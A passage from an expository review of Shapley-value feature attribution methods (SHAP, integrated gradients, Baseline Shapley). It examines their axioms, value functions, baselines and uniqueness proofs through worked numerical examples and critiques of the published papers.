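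They were trying to correct an error in earlier methods, which hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Take a model that returns 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and suppose both are. Hiding either feature leaves the prediction at 1 because the other feature is still 1. The earlier methods therefore assigned no importance to either feature.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy was to hide every possible subset of the features and average the prediction over all values the hidden features could take. If both features are hidden, the average prediction is ¾, because three of the four combinations give 1. Knowing either feature or both raises it to 1. Each feature alone is therefore worth ¼. The pair is also worth ¼, rather than the ½ that the two separate values add up to, so the interaction is −¼. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide every interaction equally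 among the features involved, because it would not exist if any one of them were missing. Each feature therefore gets ¼ − ⅛ = ⅛.

They set out this rule first and then prove that it gives the Shapley value. They then use the axioms, which they describe as attempts to capture the "fairness" of a solution, to show its advantages. Completeness makes contributions easier to compare across predictions and models. They restate symmetry and dummy in terms of a feature's influence but don't do the same for additivity, although their uniqueness theorem depends on it. Their claim that the axioms make every effect of the features visible rests on the other three axioms, so if it were true, it would also hold for any alternative to the Shapley value that satisfies those three.

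Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, added a different kind of support by showing that their method gives the same results as existing methods for additive models, in which each feature has its own separate effect. This is reassuring, but it is an easy test, because completeness, additivity and dummy already leave just one possible attribution for an additive function, as Sun and Sundararajan prove. The comparison does not test how the Shapley value treats interactions, which is where it differs from its rivals.

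The formal axioms hardly changed when researchers applied them to features instead of players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states the symmetry axiom in almost the same words for players in a game and for features of a model. The change in what a share was supposed to mean was more important.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick treated the shares as measurements of influence. They wanted to give reports to people affected by automated decisions, such as applicants refused a bank loan. In one example, a moving company uses a classifier to decide whom to hire, and it approves 20% of the women. An analyst gives every woman a random gender in the data, and the number approved stays the same. When the analyst instead gives them random values for lifting ability, more are approved.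 Lifting ability therefore influences the decisions and gender does not, even though the two are correlated.

Datta and colleagues also found that changing one feature at a time was not enough. If a classifier approves only people who are old and have a high income, changing just the age or just the income of a young person with a low income does not change the decision. In a dataset about personal income, they found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence. So they measured the influence of sets of features and used the Shapley value to divide it among the individual features.

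They say such measures were first used to divide revenue, but they also mention voting power, which is a better model for their purpose. In US presidential elections, swing states such as Pennsylvania can have more power than larger states such as California. A voting index measures how much each state affects the result rather than dividing a reward. For a measure of this kind, symmetry and dummy are ordinary requirements, since equal effects should get equal scores and no effect should get a score of zero.

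Completeness is harder to justify on this reading. Datta and colleagues say the total should be the probability that a randomly chosen person would receive a different decision. If almost everyone gets the same decision, there is little influence to divide among the features. This total is sensible, but that is not a reason to require the influences of separate features to add up to it, since features can work together or substitute for one another.

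They reject additivity, saying that it "makes little intuitive sense" in their setting. They say it would imply that multiplying the measured quantity by a constant multiplies every influence by the same constant, which they find difficult to justify. They therefore use a theorem that H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, which replaces additivity and dummy with monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a feature adds at least as much to every group of features in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. For example, if gender had a consistently greater effect on one loan application than on another, the report on the first should show a greater influence of gender.

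Monotonicity is easier to defend for a measure of influence, but Young's theorem leads to the same Shapley value, which is still additive and still scales every share with the quantity. An objection to that behaviour is therefore an objection to the method as well as the axiom. Datta and colleagues' objection is not very convincing anyway, since someone who switches from fractions to percentages would expect every influence to become a hundred times larger.

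The loan example again involves a person with a claim to fair treatment, the applicant. But the players are the applicant's age, income and gender, and the axioms govern only how influence is divided among these features. A report of that influence can satisfy every axiom even when the decision it describes is discriminatory.

### Lundberg and Lee's three properties

SHAP began with Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. An earlier version, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), still introduces the Shapley value as a way to distribute gains among players who all collaborate. In the 2017 paper the emphasis is on a different idea, that an explanation is itself a simple model. This model has the form

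$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is its attribution. Six existing methods fit this form. One of them is LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs for inputs similar to the one it explains. Another is DeepLIFT, which passes contributions back through a network from the output to the input. Lundberg and Lee then name three desirable properties:

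- Local accuracy: the explanation gives the same output as the original model for the input in question. This is completeness under another name.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. This is a form of Young's monotonicity.

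Lundberg and Lee (2017) claim that only the Shapley value satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The claim also requires symmetry, which they mistakenly treat as redundant, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes that they do not prove the claim. They conclude that methods such as LIME, which do not use the Shapley value, must violate local accuracy or consistency.

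Local accuracy justifies completeness on the grounds that a model standing in for another should reproduce its output, rather than that a bill must be paid in full. But it requires this for only one input. In the example with shares of 11 and 3, the explanation starts at 0 with neither feature present and correctly gives 14 with both. With only feature 1 present it gives 11, while the model gives 8, and with only feature 2 it gives 3, while the model gives 0. If the explanation started at −1.5 instead, with the same attributions, it would miss all four outputs by 1.5, which is half the largest error of the first version. Local accuracy rules out this second version, and whether that is an improvement depends on which outputs the user wants to reproduce.

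### The argument for axioms over tests

Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients in the same year and argued more explicitly for starting from axioms. When an attribution for an image looks wrong because it highlights the background instead of the object, the method may have failed to show how the network works, or the network may really depend on the background. An observer cannot tell which by looking at the image.

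The usual tests of attribution methods can mislead. One test changes the pixels with the highest attributions and checks whether the network's score drops. But the score may drop only because the changed image is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn by hand around the object. This penalises a method for correctly giving attribution to context that the network uses, such as the leaf beneath a butterfly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that every test they could think of failed to separate faults in the method from faults in the model or effects of altering the data. They turned to axioms because a proof about a method holds for any network and any data.

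Sarpong and Commey still made this argument in 2026, defending the use of axioms partly because the statement that a method satisfies completeness is "a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset". But they added that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

A proof that a method satisfies the axioms rules out only the faults that the axioms describe. If someone doubts that completeness is a good requirement, a proof that a method satisfies it gives them no reason to trust the method. Attributions are hard to test, which is a reason to look for another kind of evidence, but this does not make any particular axiom more plausible.

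The argument also weakens some of the evidence that Sundararajan and colleagues give for their own method. They compare pictures of attributions and find that integrated gradients reflects the distinctive features of the images better than gradients do. But if a picture may look bad because of the model rather than the attribution method, it may also look convincing by coincidence.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) takes its best practical case from chemistry. It applies integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms, which was surprising because an atom's neighbours ought to matter. The network's architecture explained the result. It did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms, so atoms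 of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed identically. The attributions had exposed a real flaw in the model. Trust in the axioms may have encouraged the researchers to suspect the model first, but they had to inspect the network to confirm the flaw.

### A gradient of zero

One of their axioms, Sensitivity(a), applies when an input differs from the baseline in just one feature. If the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. Completeness implies this, since the one feature must account for the whole difference in output.

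The example they use against plain gradients is a network with a single feature,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The output has risen by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so a method that multiplies the slope by the feature's value assigns $x$ an attribution of zero. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of that range and 0 for the second, so the average is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$.

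This is the same choice economists faced between marginal cost and average marginal cost. Both numbers are correct. The zero means that a small change to the input would not change the output, which is useful to anyone asking about small changes. The 1 accounts for the difference in output from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say every attribution method should satisfy Sensitivity(a). This is reasonable if an attribution is supposed to explain that difference, but the example does not show that users should want such an explanation.

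Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive, though they have no actual cost to divide. They say completeness is clearly desirable when the network's score is used as a number and not only to choose a label, as when a model estimates insurance premiums. By this reasoning, the case for completeness is weaker for image classifiers, where users often care only about the label.

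The 2017 paper gives the same reason for linearity as Sun and Sundararajan did in 2011, but makes a stronger claim about uniqueness. Sun and Sundararajan only suspected that a theorem from cost sharing, under which dummy and additivity lead to path methods, would also hold for attributions. The 2017 paper asserts that a version of it holds because the two problems correspond mathematically. Lundstrom and colleagues later corrected this claim.

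Integrated gradients also took less computation than the Shapley value. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them one at a time in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated gradients needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations for a good approximation.

### Implementation invariance

The other axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call fundamental is implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that give the same output for every input receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Economists had never stated such an axiom because they worked directly with the cost function, which made the condition implicit, as Sundararajan and colleagues note.

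A neural network has inner workings that a method can use, and some methods do. The 2017 paper gives two small networks that both return $x_1 - 1 - x_2$ if this is positive and zero otherwise (for inputs that are not negative). The first subtracts the 1 after $x_1$ has passed through a ReLU unit, and the second subtracts it before. At the input $(3, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, the output of both is 1. Their attributions are:

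| | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Second network | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

At each unit, DeepLIFT multiplies the contributions by the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. In the first network, the input to the last unit goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In the second, the subtraction has already reduced the first contribution to 2. The input and output of the last unit both go from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT leaves the contributions of 2 and −1 unchanged.

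Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons for wanting identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. First, attributing an output ordinarily means assigning credit or blame for it to the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. Second, training can lead to different weights that produce the same function, depending on where it starts, and it would be undesirable for the attributions to depend on that starting point.

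These reasons are good if the user wants to know how outputs depend on inputs, which is the paper's stated aim, but weaker if the user wants to know how the network arrived at its output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the axiom on the grounds that attributions might otherwise carry information about the architecture, but a user interested in the mechanism may want that information. In the example, DeepLIFT's different answers reflect a real difference in where the subtraction takes place. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address the logic a network uses, and a method that satisfies implementation invariance cannot distinguish between two kinds of logic that produce the same function.

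### Lundberg and Lee's user study

Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should agree with those of people who understand the model, so they tested their theory by comparing attributions with human judgement. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to assign credit for the output of two simple models.

In the first task, 30 people were asked to explain a sickness score. The score was 5 if a patient had only one of two symptoms, fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. The participants divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. In the second task, 52 people read a story about three men who earned money together based on the highest number of questions any of them answered correctly. The first man got 5 right, the second 4 and the third none, so they received $5, and the participants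 divided this profit among the three.

Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer in each task with the results of SHAP, LIME and, for the second task, DeepLIFT. They found much stronger agreement with SHAP than with the other methods. They did not report how many participants gave that answer, so it could have been a minority.

The first task is about features, but it can't distinguish the Shapley value from many of its rivals. Fever and cough have interchangeable roles, so any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness assigns 1 to each. Participants also had to divide the score, so the task did not test whether they would have wanted numbers that add up to it. The agreed answer could mislead a patient because it gives the fever a positive contribution of 1, although without the fever the score would rise from 2 to 5.

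The second task is a better test of the Shapley value, which gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. Either of the first two men could have secured the first $4, so they split it equally, and the first man alone gets the last dollar. The Aumann-Shapley method would give him all $5, because his score stays the highest as all the scores rise proportionally from zero. But this task asked people to divide money among persons, as the early users of these rules did, and participants may have felt that the second man deserved something for answering four questions correctly. Their answers are therefore evidence that the Shapley value matches common intuitions about fair shares, but poor evidence that it explains a model, because the same people might have answered differently about three numbers that were not tied to people.

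Lundberg and Lee nevertheless apply the result to neural networks. They say that SHAP's better performance in this task addresses an open problem in how DeepLIFT treats max pooling, an operation that passes on only the largest of several values. Given 5, 4 and 0, the operation passes on 5, and it would still do so if the 4 fell to zero. A person who could have earned $4 without the first man has some claim to a share of the money, but that argument doesn't apply to a value in a network. Assigning the 4 a share of 2 would need a different justification, such as a user's interest in what the operation would pass on if the largest value were missing.

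## One theorem, many explanations, 2018 to 2020

When max pooling's largest input is removed, its output depends on what replaces that input. Suppose the two largest inputs are 5 and 4. If 0 replaces the 5, the output is 4. If 4.5 replaces it, perhaps because that is the input's average over many examples, the output is 4.5. Shapley's theorem doesn't determine which replacement to use, because it starts from a value function that already assigns a value to every group of features.

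In 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi listed several methods that apply the Shapley value to a model's prediction and found that these methods can give very different attributions for the same model and input. In the abstract of their revised preprint, they wrote that this makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". Their abstract published in 2020 uses "inapplicable", which seems more accurate. Once someone has fixed a value function, the theorem holds and only one division satisfies the axioms. But two people can accept every axiom, make no mistakes, and still get different attributions because they chose different value functions.

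### Three ways of making a feature absent

Suppose that a bank's model scores loan applicants by age and income, and that an applicant is 60. To calculate what her age contributes on its own, an analyst needs the model's output with her income absent. There are three main options:

- Baseline: the analyst fills in the income of one reference applicant. The worth of a set $S$ of present features is $f(x_S;\, x'_{N\setminus S})$, as in Baseline Shapley.
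- Interventional (some papers say marginal): the analyst fills in the income of every applicant in the data in turn and averages the outputs. The worth is $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S;\, X_{N\setminus S})]$, where $X$ is a random row of the data.
- Conditional: the analyst averages the outputs for those applicants in the data who really are 60. The worth is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.

In each case, the analyst also subtracts the worth of the empty set. If age and income are independent, the conditional and interventional options agree, because 60-year-olds then have the same distribution of incomes as everyone else. The interventional attributions are the average of the Baseline Shapley attributions computed using each row of the data as the baseline.

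Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages. Because these are hard to compute, they approximated them with interventional averages, assuming that the features are independent. A version for decision trees followed in 2018. Sundararajan and Najmi found the tree version's assumptions unclear, and they report that Lundberg explained in an email that it assumed "the distribution generated by the tree". By 2019, the name SHAP covered several different calculations.

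### An unused feature with a share of 11.25

Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with the model $f(x, y) = y^2$, which ignores $x$. The data contain three kinds of row, and the first is very rare:

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

When $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, the average output is about 2.5. At the input $(5, 5)$ there are therefore 22.5 units to divide.

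Under the conditional option, making $x$ present means looking only at rows where $x$ is 5. All such rows have an output of 25, so $x$ alone is worth 22.5, and so is $y$ alone. Whichever feature joins first gets all 22.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 11.25 on average, even though changing $x$ never changes the output.

Under the interventional option, the analyst sets $x$ to 5 and takes $y$ from the data. The average output stays at 2.5, so $x$ gets 0 and $y$ gets 22.5. Baseline Shapley also assigns 0 to $x$, but it assigns 24 to $y$ if the baseline is $(1, 1)$ and 21 if it is $(1, 2)$.

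The conditional attribution satisfies the dummy axiom in Shapley's theorem, although it appears to violate it. The axiom applies to the value function, and $x$ is not a dummy in the conditional value function because it adds 22.5 when it joins first. A user who expects an unused feature to get zero is applying the axiom to the model instead. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the axioms still hold for the conditional value function but have no natural interpretation there.

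They also present the example as a failure of linearity. Adding a second model, $x$, to the first gives $x + y^2$, for which the conditional option assigns each feature 13.25. But if $y$ is the only feature listed for the first model and $x$ the only one listed for the second, $y$ gets 22.5 from the first and nothing from the second, for a total of 22.5 rather than 13.25. This seems to be the dummy problem again. If both features are listed for both models, $y$ gets 11.25 from the first and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. Linearity therefore holds as long as the list of features stays the same, but listing a feature that the model ignores changes the attributions. This also matters for the duplicated features that Kumar and colleagues discuss.

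Continuous measurements easily produce the same situation as the rare row. If each of an input's values occurs only once in the data, any single feature is enough to identify the row, and all features get equal shares whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, yet the conditional option gave the other seven nonzero attributions. They note that a tiny amount of noise in the data would make all ten attributions identical. An analyst can avoid this by averaging over rows with similar rather than equal values, but the attributions then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

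### Observing a value and setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional option is correct in principle. In their view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation was better than the definition it was meant to approximate, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately were making it worse.

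The argument relies on a distinction from Judea Pearl's work on causality, between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Suppose a hidden common cause affects three features. Observing the first feature also gives information about the other two, so the expected output may change because of them. Setting the first feature by hand leaves the other two as they were, so any change in the expected output is due to the first.

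Janzing and colleagues then distinguish a person's properties from the numbers entered into the model. An analyst can enter a different age without changing the applicant's actual age or income. The numbers cause the output, regardless of what causes age and income in the world. The analyst therefore needs no theory of those causes, and the expected output after setting some of the inputs is exactly the interventional average.

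This is convincing if the user wants to know which inputs the model responds to. It also justifies the dummy axiom without appealing to fairness, because a nonzero share for $x$ in the example would falsely suggest that the model responds to $x$. Applied to the model, the axiom rules out the conditional option in general. But this version of the axiom isn't part of Shapley's theorem, and it doesn't settle the choice between the interventional option and a baseline, since both satisfy it.

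The experiments that Janzing and colleagues report add less. They used linear models and took the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its distance from its mean. Interventional attributions had smaller errors than conditional ones, both on artificial data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. But for a linear model, the interventional Shapley value equals this "correct" attribution by simple algebra. The experiments can show how accurately the software estimates that value, but someone who prefers conditional attributions would not accept it as the correct answer.

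The conditional option is still useful because it shows what knowing a feature tells someone about the output. In the table above, knowing that $x$ is 5 is enough to predict an output of 25. The conditional option also uses only inputs that occur in the data, whereas the interventional calculation runs the model on $(1, 5)$, $(5, 1)$ and $(5, 2)$, none of which appear in the table. This is harmless for $y^2$, but a neural network may give erratic outputs for combinations unlike its training data, and the attribution would then depend partly on outputs that the network would never give in use.

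Later work has not settled the matter. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) supports Janzing and colleagues and calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed" for correlated features because it equates correlation with causation. That criticism applies when users read the attributions as causes. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) finds critical limitations in the value functions of both Janzing and colleagues and Sundararajan and Najmi, and proposes different value functions.

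### Choosing what to compare with

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, studied the same problem at about the same time. They adapted the moving company of Datta and colleagues. In their version, 10% of applicants are women who are not good lifters, 40% are men who are not good lifters, and 50% are men who are. One model hires all men, and the other hires only men who are good lifters. Merrick and Taly calculated the following attributions for a man who lifts well, whom both models would hire:

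| Method | Hires all men: sex, lifting | Hires men who lift well: sex, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP as originally defined (conditional) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |
| KernelSHAP (interventional) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Datta and colleagues (each absent feature drawn separately) | 0.10, 0 | 0.075, 0.475 |
| Štrumbelj and Kononenko (all values equally likely) | 0.50, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |

Every row contains Shapley values. For the model that hires all men, the conditional option gives sex and lifting equal shares, which hides that the model decides by sex alone. With other models it could make the opposite mistake. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

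The second model needs both features, and this applicant has both, but only the last method gives the two features equal shares. Merrick and Taly regard the unequal shares as an artefact of the data. Nine in ten applicants are men but only half lift well, so being a man distinguishes this applicant from the others less than lifting well does.

Sundararajan and Najmi present a similar example as a failure of symmetry. The model is $x_1 + x_2$, and each feature is either 1 or 2. At the input $(2, 2)$, the feature that is less often 2 gets the larger attribution. Janzing and colleagues reply that it should, because the value further from its mean contributes more to an unusual output. By that reasoning, a feature at its mean contributes nothing, however strongly the output depends on it.

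In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, one model is $\sqrt{x} + y$ and the other is $x + y$, and $x$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. At $x = 2$, the attribution of $x$ is about 0.032 in the first model and 0 in the second, although the second responds more strongly to $x$. These attributions reasonably explain why each model's output differs from its average, but they would mislead a user who wanted to know how sensitive the model is to $x$.

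Merrick and Taly propose making the comparison explicit. They prove that the attributions in the last three rows are averages of comparisons with single reference inputs, and that the methods differ only in how they weight the references. They also draw on psychological research, according to which people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. A student who gets a B+ from grading software probably wants to know how her essay differs from those that got an A−, rather than from all essays. Merrick and Taly therefore want the user to choose the references deliberately.

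They tried this on a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model had given a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, and she was rejected. When her application was compared with all applications, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each got an attribution of 0.00. When it was compared with accepted applications only, they got 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the highest attribution in both cases, at 0.10 and 0.11. A user who saw only the first comparison might conclude that her income and credit score had played no part in the rejection.

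An average over many references can also hide a feature's effects. For one prediction of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in over 60% of the comparisons with individual references. It raised the prediction relative to some references and lowered it relative to others, so its effects mostly cancelled out in the average.

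Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that when a bank refuses someone a loan, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation mentions only things she can change. This works because Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients always give zero to a feature that equals its baseline value. Such an explanation may suit an applicant who wants advice, but a bank could choose the same baseline to give age zero in a model that relies heavily on it, and the attribution would still satisfy every axiom.

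### Rewriting a model as two bills

Sundararajan and Najmi kept using axioms, but stated them for the model instead of the value function and looked for a uniqueness theorem based on them. Friedman and Moulin had already proved such theorems for cost sharing, but only for demands that start at zero and costs that never fall as demand rises. To extend these theorems to models, Sundararajan and Najmi showed that if a method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, its attributions for any model with bounded slopes are the differences between its cost shares in two cost-sharing problems.

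The proof first moves the zero point of each feature to its baseline. If a feature lies below its baseline, the proof also reverses its scale, like counting degrees of cold instead of warmth. Every feature then has a demand of zero or more. Affine scale invariance ensures that these changes don't affect the attributions.

The next step deals with outputs that fall. Take the model $x_1x_2 - 4x_1$ at the input $(2, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Its output is $-2$, and its slope in $x_1$ is never below $-4$. Adding $4x_1 + 4x_2$ gives $x_1x_2 + 4x_2$, which never falls. The model is therefore the difference between two costs that never fall, and linearity makes the attributions the difference between the two sets of cost shares:

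| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of $x_1x_2 + 4x_2$ | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Shares of $4x_1 + 4x_2$ | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Attributions | −5 | 3 | −2 |

The theorems of Friedman and Moulin now apply to models. Apart from some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. With proportionality in place of demand monotonicity, the only method is integrated gradients. (The preprint leaves completeness out of both lists, but the proof needs it. Without it, a method that gave every feature zero would also qualify.)

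This is the strongest formal defence of the two methods. Its dummy axiom refers to features the model ignores, so the problem with $y^2$ does not arise. Sundararajan and Najmi's claim to a "proper uniqueness result" is fair, though the user still has to supply the baseline.

The reduction carries over the mathematics of cost sharing but not its justification, so the theorem does not show that features should receive what an acceptable bill would charge them. Nobody owes the 18 or the 20 in the table, and no department can object to how they were calculated. Adding $10x_1 + 10x_2$ instead would have produced two much larger bills and the same attributions. The proof also assumes linearity and affine scale invariance, so it gives no reason to accept them, and the theorem does not strengthen Sundararajan and Najmi's own reason for linearity.

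### The minimum and the cube

Those who accept the shared axioms still have to choose between demand monotonicity and proportionality. Sundararajan and Najmi compare integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(5, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients gives everything to the smaller feature, as it did at the earlier input of $(1, 3)$, so the attributions are 0 and 1. Baseline Shapley should give one half to each feature.

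The preprint of February 2020, however, gives 2.5 and −1.5 as the Baseline Shapley attributions. These numbers result from dropping an absent feature from the minimum instead of setting it to zero. The first feature alone is then worth $\min(5) = 5$, the second alone is worth 1, and the two together are worth 1. If the first feature joins first, it adds 5 and the second adds −4. In the other order, the second adds 1 and the first adds nothing. Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orders gives 2.5 and −1.5.

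Sundararajan and Najmi call this result "intuitively reasonable" if one thinks of $x_1$ as trying to increase the minimum and $x_2$ as trying to decrease it. That interpretation is sensible for a calculation that drops features, but not for the one they had defined. Both pairs of numbers are Shapley values for the same model and input, and both add up to 1, but the second feature raises the output in one pair and lowers it in the other because the two calculations define a feature's absence differently. The slip suggests that an attribution's intuitive appeal is weak evidence for it, since Sundararajan and Najmi found a plausible interpretation for numbers that came from the wrong value function.

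Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity here, just as the Aumann-Shapley method did when Ben ordered more parts. If $x_2$ rises from 1 to 6, the output rises from 1 to 5, but the attribution of $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that a user who sees such a fall may conclude that the output goes down when the feature goes up. This is a reason to want demand monotonicity in an explanation even if features have no interests.

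Proportionality has a similar defence. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the same input and baseline, the output is 216:

| | $x_1 = 5$ | $x_2 = 1$ | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 180 | 36 | 36 and 36 |
| Baseline Shapley | 170 | 46 | 34 and 46 |

The model depends only on the sum, so its slope is the same in both features at every point, and integrated gradients divides the output in the ratio 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley averages what each feature adds when it joins first and when it joins second. Those amounts are 125 and 215 for $x_1$, and 1 and 91 for $x_2$, so the averages come to 34 per unit of $x_1$ and 46 per unit of $x_2$. Sundararajan and Najmi say only that the results of integrated gradients seem "a bit more principled". A user who saw the per-unit figures from Baseline Shapley might wrongly think that the model gives more weight to a unit of $x_2$ than to a unit of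 $x_1$.

Each axiom therefore prevents a mistake that a user could make, but the uniqueness results imply that no method satisfies both along with the other axioms. Baseline Shapley can lead users to make the mistake about units, and integrated gradients the one about direction. Which mistake is worse depends on what the user is likely to infer, so it can't be decided from the axioms.

The methods also treat powers differently. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives the attributions for models that contain $x_1x_2^2$. With a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley gives each feature half of this term, because the term is zero if either feature is absent. Integrated gradients gives one third to $x_1$ and two thirds to $x_2$, in effect counting $x_2$ once for each time it appears in the product. Feng and colleagues found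 that the differences were not very large in their simulations with small neural networks. They recommend Baseline Shapley because it also works for models based on decision trees, which lack the gradients that integrated gradients needs.

Someone who accepts neither demand monotonicity nor proportionality has many more methods to choose from. In *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026) introduce a family of methods that switch on several features at a time in random order. Switching on one feature at a time gives Baseline Shapley, and switching on all of them at once gives integrated gradients. Schut and colleagues prove that every method in the family satisfies the same eight axioms, including completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry and affine scale invariance. They then compare their method with others by deleting the pixels with the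 highest attributions and measuring how quickly the network's score falls, the kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues had hoped axioms would make unnecessary.

### The missing axiom in Lundberg and Lee's proof

Sundararajan and Najmi also gave a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency make symmetry redundant. Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$ and an input where all three features equal 1, though they are almost always 0 in the data. The Shapley value gives each feature one third of the credit. Another method adds the features in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$ and credits each with the resulting change in the output, so $x_3$ gets all the credit. This method satisfies all three of Lundberg and Lee's properties but violates symmetry, because it treats interchangeable features differently.

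Deep SHAP, a variant that applies the Shapley value layer by layer instead of to the whole network, drew a separate objection. If a network multiplies three inputs as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, Deep SHAP gives half the credit to $x_3$ and a quarter to each of the others. If the network computes the same product as $x_1(x_2x_3)$, half goes to $x_1$ instead. The Shapley axioms can therefore hold for each layer without holding for the whole network.

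David van Batenburg reworked the uniqueness theorem in his 2025 bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. He traced the error to a step where Lundberg and Lee swap two features and assume the attributions swap too, which already requires symmetry. He found two other problems. When a feature is missing from the input, Lundberg and Lee's formula can give attributions with the wrong total. Missingness can also conflict with symmetry, if a missing feature must get both zero and the same share as an identical feature that is present.

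Van Batenburg applies symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present, and proves that the Shapley value is then the only method that satisfies all four properties. The repair is fairly small, because H. Peyton Young's original theorem already included symmetry. It does not solve the larger problem that Sundararajan and Najmi found, because the proof assumes a fixed rule for turning a set of present features into an input for the model. His thesis mentions two such rules, averaging over the training data and filling in fixed values, and the theorem holds for either.

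## Testing each axiom as a rule for explanation, 2019 to 2021

Even when people agree on a value function, the axioms may not suit features, because a set of shares can satisfy an axiom and still mislead someone who wants to understand a model. Between 2019 and 2021, critics looked for small examples of this. Most of their examples do show this, though some count against a different axiom from the one the critics blamed.

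### Completeness and a shared taxi

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, imagine three passengers who share a taxi and live along the same route. The fare is 3 to the first home, 7 to the second and 10 to the third, so the worth of any group is the fare to its most distant home. Under the Shapley value, the passengers pay 1, 3 and 6.

These fares are sensible, and all four axioms are used to derive them. Additivity lets us split the ride into three legs that cost 3, 4 and 3. Everyone needs the first leg, so by symmetry and completeness each passenger pays 1 for it. By the dummy axiom, the first passenger, who is already home, pays nothing for the second leg, and the other two pay 2 each. The third passenger pays the full 3 for the last leg.

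If the players are features and a group's worth is how well a model performs with only those features, the third feature achieves 10 by itself and the others add nothing to it. Someone who wants an accurate model that uses few features should keep only the third, yet the first two still get shares of 1 and 3. Fryer and colleagues produced the same pattern with artificial data. Their model returns the largest of three inputs, which vary around 5, 10 and 20. The third input alone reduces the error as much as all three together, but the shares are 70, 151 and 325.

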